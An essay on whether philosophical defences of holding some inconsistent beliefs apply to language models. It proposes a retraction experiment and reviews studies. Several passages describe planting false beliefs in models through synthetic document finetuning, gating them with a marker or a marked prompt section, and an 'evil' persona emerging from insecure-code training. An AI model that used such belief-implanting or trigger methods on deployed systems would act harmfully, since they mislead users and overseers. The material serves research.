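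Models can also be too reluctant to change their answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) is about answers that conflict with a model's own replies to other questions. A model might include Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but answer "Chicago" when asked where she was born. The models sometimes retracted the first answer but usually kept it. Probes suggested that they tended to keep answers that they internally represented as true.

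The simplest feedback in *Feedback Friction* (2025) is "The answer is wrong!", which again is about a single answer. *ReviseQA*, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, tests whether models can revise their conclusions when someone adds or withdraws information over several turns. That is closer to changing a belief for a good reason, but the model can see which information has changed.

No published experiment appears to tell a model that exactly one of many answers is wrong, without saying which, and then record what it retracts. Such a test would not be difficult to run:

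1. Give the model 100 questions on separate subjects, each with a short passage from a reliable source that supports an answer. One of the passages contains a mistake. Check that the model follows the passages, so that it has good evidence for every answer but exactly one answer is wrong.
2. Tell it that an examiner has marked the answers and found exactly one mistake, but don't say where.
3. Make many copies of the conversation and ask one thing in each. Some copies get one of the original questions again, and others get a question about the model's confidence in an answer, about whether all the answers are right, or about whether the examiner is right. Using separate copies prevents one reply from influencing the next.
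4. Repeat the test with a message that is no evidence of a mistake, for example that exactly one of the questions also appeared in last year's quiz. If the model withdraws just as many answers after this message, it is reacting to the interruption and not to the evidence.

A model that keeps all 100 answers and accepts the examiner's report is in Anita's position, so its credences in the answers should add up to 99. If they add up to 99.5, they are incoherent. If the model accepts the report but also states that all its answers are right, it has made inconsistent assertions of a kind that Anita avoids. If the total depends heavily on how the researchers measure confidence, they haven't yet found out what the model's credences are. Since GPT-OSS-120B was far more coherent when it saw all its forecasts together, the researchers should also ask about all 100 answers at once.

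The number of answers should vary too, because the philosophical theories differ about whether it matters. With equally good evidence for every answer and one known mistake, they imply the following:

| Number of answers | Probability that each is right | Threshold view, with a threshold of 0.95 | Smith's normic theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Suspend judgement | No answer is justified |
| 3 | 0.67 | Suspend judgement | No answer is justified |
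| 10 | 0.90 | Suspend judgement | No answer is justified |
| 100 | 0.99 | Keep every answer | No answer is justified |

The results would show whether a model responds to how probable its answers are or only to being told that there is a mistake. Because a model may be irrational, they wouldn't settle which theory is right.

Researchers could also support one answer with a much weaker source than the rest. On the threshold view, the model might then have to suspend judgement about that answer, while Smith's theory can imply that the model is justified in believing that the answer is wrong. Smith thinks Anita may keep her answers for now but should look for the mistake, so researchers could give the model a search engine and see whether it starts checking its answers before anyone suggests it.

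## Where the arguments apply to learned systems and where they fail

A test modelled on Anita's quiz would show which answers a language model withdraws, but not whether it should withdraw them. That depends on whether the arguments about Anita also apply to a *learned system*, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules or a stored list of facts. Philosophers wrote those arguments with people in mind, and some of the arguments assume things about memory and attention that may not be true of a trained network.

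### Arguments that need only credences and evidence

The threshold view makes no such assumptions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a credence of 0.97 in each answer and is *well calibrated*, meaning that about 97% of the answers it gives with that credence are right. The expected number of mistakes is then about three. If the answers are independent, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.952. With a threshold of 0.95, the model should believe every answer and also believe that at least one is wrong.

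A model's mistakes may not be independent, since one misleading source could affect many answers. But its developers can check this by testing it on thousands of similar questions in batches of 100 and counting how many batches contain a mistake. A model given these results would have a much better reason to believe it had made a mistake than Makinson's author does.

Easwaran's accuracy argument also requires that the believer gains from true beliefs and loses from false ones. Fine-tuning can give a model both. Suppose graders score its answers as Easwaran scores beliefs, adding points for right answers, subtracting points for wrong ones, and giving nothing for "I don't know". The model then does best by answering only when its credence is above a threshold set by those points. If the graders subtract nothing for wrong answers, it does best by answering however unsure it is. Its answers would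 then be more like the guess that Venus Williams will win the tournament than like Anita's beliefs.

Both arguments assume that the model's credences are real. Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence for this in the strongest models. The single number they inferred for each case also predicted decisions on subjects and in wordings left out of the data used to fit their statistical model, and adding a second number brought no detectable improvement. They accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the models have beliefs. But if a state works like a credence and tracks how likely an answer is to be true, the threshold view seems to need nothing more.

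Smith's theory is harder to apply to language models. If Anita gets a question wrong, something must explain it, such as a bad textbook. But a model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so if "Sydney" has a probability of 0.01, the model will occasionally write it even when nothing has gone wrong. Such a mistake is like a winning lottery ticket, which is unlikely but needs no special explanation. On Smith's theory, someone relying on the model may therefore be justified in believing only that its answer is very likely to be right. This problem disappears if the model always picks the most likely word, and it affects what the model writes more than what it believes.

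### Whether training text is evidence

Evidentialists say that a belief must fit the evidence a person *has*. Text in a model's prompt seems to count as evidence the model has, because the model can consult it and refer to it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false statements in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with a statement, it nearly always mentioned where the statement had come from.

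Training text is different because the model no longer has the documents after training. Hofweber and colleagues stress that the text in pre-training is also just a pattern for the model to match. People forget their sources too, but they may still know that they are generally right about a subject, as Feldman did about politicians. A model could have the same kind of evidence about its own reliability.

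We can also ask whether training affects a model the way evidence affects a sensible reader. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages, a method they call *synthetic document finetuning*. Llama typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

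Someone who read thousands of documents that all agreed about baking would have good evidence too, but a sensible reader would also care who wrote them. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to how far the model accepted the claims. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim clearly and were consistent with one another. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to favour trustworthy-looking sources, so the question isn't settled.

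A model's own account of its reasons may not show what evidence it has. When Sutradhar and Roger trained models to accept false statements, the models sometimes invented authorities to support those statements and dismissed the truth as out of date. If Anita invented authorities in this way, an evidentialist would not count them as part of her evidence.

Training text is always a cause of what a model believes, but it is unclear how much of that text counts as evidence the model has. The evidentialist argument for keeping every answer applies most clearly when the prompt contains the support for each answer, as in a test that supplies a passage with every question.

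### What else changes when one belief changes

Harman's argument requires more than credences and evidence, because his conservatism relies on counting the explicit beliefs that a person adds and drops. A single training step can slightly alter every weight in a network, but the weights are not beliefs, so it is unclear what to count.

One could instead count a model's answers. In *knowledge editing*, engineers adjust a model's weights to change one fact, such as which team an athlete plays for. Answers that depend on the team should then change too, while others, such as the athlete's nationality, should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an old six-billion-parameter model. On average, 62.5% of the related answers that should have changed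 did, but 64.7% of the answers that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

These figures depend heavily on which related facts the researchers choose. *SUIT* (2025) reports 100 single edits about well-known subjects. After edits by three methods, models got logical consequences of the new fact right only 19% to 26% of the time. One of the methods, AlphaEdit, scored 100% on one test of whether other facts survived and about 60% on another. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it spoiled 71% of the facts it should have left alone. Still, none of the methods could reliably change a belief and everything that depends on it without changing anything else.

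These changes are large by Harman's measure, but engineers make them, not the model itself. If a surgeon damaged a patient's memory, we wouldn't conclude that the patient was bad at revising beliefs. Planting a claim with documents is closer to ordinary learning, and it gave better results. When Slocum and colleagues asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, it tended to use the false temperature. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did badly on similar tests.

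But the claim may have spread because the training covered so many contexts, not because the model worked out what followed. When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of a single description, it accepted the claim about as readily when asked directly, but its related answers changed much less. A baker, by contrast, could hear the new temperature once and work out that the oven would wear out sooner.

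It is also hard to say which answers should change after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticizes the usual treatment of edits as belief revision, partly because some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by writing, for each claim, a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Conservatism means making the smallest change, but without such a description there may not be one. A person who came to believe something strange about gravity would face the same problem.

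### Clutter without a list

The clutter avoidance argument depends on explicit beliefs taking up limited space. But a network has the same number of weights however much it learns, and a new fact does not need a free slot.

Learning still has side effects. After Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents about one false claim, the models tended to mention it even when answering only distantly related questions. The researchers reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting every document about the claim with a special marker, which taught the model to bring up the claim mainly when the marker was present. Sutradhar and Roger found a less obvious effect, that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The researchers tested this by asking models whether various things, including the made-up Ondari River,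 were real or fictional.

So a network may be better off not learning something because the new information could interfere with what it already stores, not because it has run out of room. Harman's principle applies better to a conversation, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Filling that space with trivial consequences of what is already there would be wasteful, as it would be for a person.

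Harman argued that people have all-or-nothing beliefs because they couldn't manage all the credences they would otherwise need. This argument is also weaker for learned systems, because a model can calculate a credence when asked instead of storing one for every combination of propositions. But credences calculated separately may be inconsistent with each other, and tests of models' forecasts have often found such inconsistencies.

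### Noticing a conflict and leaving it alone

Harman's first exception requires a person to notice an inconsistency and put up with it for now. A language model can do something similar within a conversation. It can write that one of its answers must be wrong and that it can't tell which, then carry on with the task.

But this need not alter its weights. Unless the developers train it on the conversation, or the system saves a note for later, the next conversation will begin with the same conflict and no record that anyone noticed it. The bookkeeper could look for her mistake in the morning, but a conflict that the model leaves unresolved will not come up again unless somebody raises it.

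A model that notices a conflict may also remove it. Slocum and colleagues planted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B and asked it to think critically before answering. In one case, it recalled that 350°F is common advice, considered both temperatures and chose 450°F. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on the planted beliefs, and the model rarely reversed a choice once it had made one. This looks like conservatism, but not a kind Harman would recommend, because the model kept a false belief despite recalling a good reason to doubt it.

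Harman also advises people to isolate a contradiction they can't resolve, as physicists did with Bohr's atom. A model can seem to do the same when it answers differently in different contexts. The model that believed in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text stating the law, it could identify the law as false.

Nobody had decided to keep those two answers separate. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the same thing as a practical problem. Their models could often state a planted fact when asked directly but did not use it when carrying out a task. For example, a model that has learned that European regulators prefer defensive programming, a cautious style of writing code, might not apply this when asked to reorganize a program in a particular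 programming language, unless the training documents mentioned that language. The fact has no effect because nothing in the task prompts the model to recall it.

Sutradhar and Roger deliberately created such a separation. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim stated before each document in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to believe whatever claim appeared there and otherwise behave normally. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and in one test they asked the model for help with a travel guide to the Canadian capital.

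They measured how often the model acted on claims that were absent from its training, without citing the prompt as their source. On simple questions, this rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. They also chose a training speed at which the model did not start to accept false claims when the marked part was missing. The beliefs were shallower than those planted one at a time, and the model gave them up more easily when a user objected.

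One set of weights can therefore produce opposite answers, depending on the prompt. But the researchers isolated the conflicting answers, and the model did not have to detect any conflict. A model would follow Harman's advice only if it detected that two of its beliefs conflicted and avoided using them together. It could do this within a conversation, but giving different answers to different prompts is not evidence that it has.

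### Whose beliefs they are

Suppose a model writes in one conversation that Canberra is the capital of Australia and in another that Sydney is. If the believer is the model as a whole, it believes two things that cannot both be true. But if each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree, and each may be consistent.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what holds the beliefs. Some philosophers reject the model as a whole because its behavior varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires would predict it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run on computers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin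 call a *virtual instance*.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even this is a lasting believer. He argues that little connects one step of a conversation to the next except the written transcript and the similar weights that process it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between steps, because a model calculating the next token also draws on results it saved while processing every earlier one. In Llama 3 70B, the calculation after 100 tokens uses 64,000 connections to these saved results (8 × 80 × 100).

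The number alone doesn't prove that there is one believer, but the connections matter for consistency, because we can reasonably criticize someone for a conflict between two beliefs only if they could consider them together. A model can do that within a conversation, but it can't compare what it is writing now with what another copy is writing to somebody else.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a *persona*, a character that the model adopts within one conversation or across many. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to adopt a broadly "evil" character that also appears on unrelated subjects. If a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the earth is flat, that belief belongs to the character and does not make the model inconsistent.

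One candidate may not have to serve every purpose. Smolin and Wilder found that one copy's replies usually helped to predict the decisions of another copy that had reasoned separately about the same case, although a copy's own replies were generally better predictors. It would be sensible to attribute a belief to the model when it stays the same across conversations, and to the conversation when it depends on what has happened there. If an examiner tells a model that one of its 100 answers is wrong, the model learns this in a conversation, so that conversation, and any copies that continue it, would be in Anita's position.

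### Whether people store separate beliefs

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, because people may not fit Harman's description either. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks of belief as ruling out ways the world might be, rather than as storing sentences. By itself, this seems to imply that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, including all of logic. Stalnaker's answer, a view of the kind Johnston criticized, is that people divide their beliefs into fragments and may never combine the information in different fragments.

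Schwarz describes a chess player who learns how an opponent can force checkmate. The player already knew where every piece could move but had not put this information together. Schwarz thinks we need to know how people store and retrieve information to understand such failures. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, similarly argues that we can't properly judge whether someone's actions are rational without a theory of memory, including how people divide their beliefs into compartments. Højmark and Scheurer's models could state a fact but not use it. People fail in the same way when they remember a friend's allergy only after cooking dinner.

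Harman himself came to doubt that reasoning goes step by step through a list. In 2011 he wrote that it almost certainly involves *parallel constraint satisfaction*. In computer models of this, each claim is a point in a network. Claims that support each other raise each other's strength, claims that conflict lower it, and the strengths adjust across the whole network until they stop changing.

Harman describes experiments with mock jurors that fit this account. Experimenters first asked people about general matters, such as whether posting on a computer bulletin board is more like writing in a newspaper or talking on the telephone, and then gave them a difficult case to which these matters were relevant. People disagreed about the verdict, but most were very confident in their own, and their opinions on the general matters had shifted to fit it. Harman concludes that telling jurors to ignore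 a piece of evidence may come too late, because the evidence may already have changed their other opinions.

If people reason like this, one new consideration can change many of their attitudes at once. Yet in the same paper, Harman describes reasoning as making relatively small changes by addition and subtraction, which is hard to reconcile with jurors whose other opinions all moved a little. Counting beliefs is therefore a poor measure for people as well as for networks. The experiments also give a reason to distrust coherence, since the jurors ended up with coherent opinions and too much confidence in them.

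Constraint satisfaction could explain why Anita keeps her answers without counting anything. The quizmaster's report conflicts with her 100 answers only as a group, so it would weaken each of them slightly. Each answer has strong support of its own, so she could keep them all and still accept the report. If Anita had given only two answers, the report would weaken each of them much more, and she would probably lose confidence in both. Harman doesn't discuss this case, and the outcome would depend on the strengths of the connections. The explanation would also cover only what Anita does, not why she is right to do it. But it doesn't need a stored list of beliefs, so it could apply to a trained network too.

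### Differences that remain

Two assumptions in Harman's account of belief therefore fit neither people nor networks very well: that beliefs are separate items, and that conflicting beliefs stay apart only when somebody keeps them apart. These problems don't show that his conclusion is right for people and wrong for machines.

Anita and a model also differ in other ways. If Anita looks up an answer she got wrong, she will probably remember the right one next week, but a model's weights don't change when it finds a mistake during a conversation. Anita also has only one life in which to use her beliefs, while a model's weights may produce thousands of conversations at once, none of which can learn from the others. Engineers could reduce both differences by giving models a lasting memory or by training them continually. People may also pay more attention than models do to who is telling them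 something, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment.

Because of these differences, a defence of inconsistency can apply to a model's answers in a conversation without applying to its weights. The model may have good evidence for every answer, know that one is wrong and have no way to tell which. It can then keep its answers for the same reasons as Anita. The weights can't notice a conflict or decide to tolerate it, so the developers have to make that decision, and they can look for the mistake and retrain the model.

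Something like Harman's conservatism applies when developers decide whether to correct a known mistake. If correcting one false answer would make several true ones false, as often happened with the editing methods Huang and colleagues tested, it may be better to leave the mistake alone until there is a safer way to fix it.
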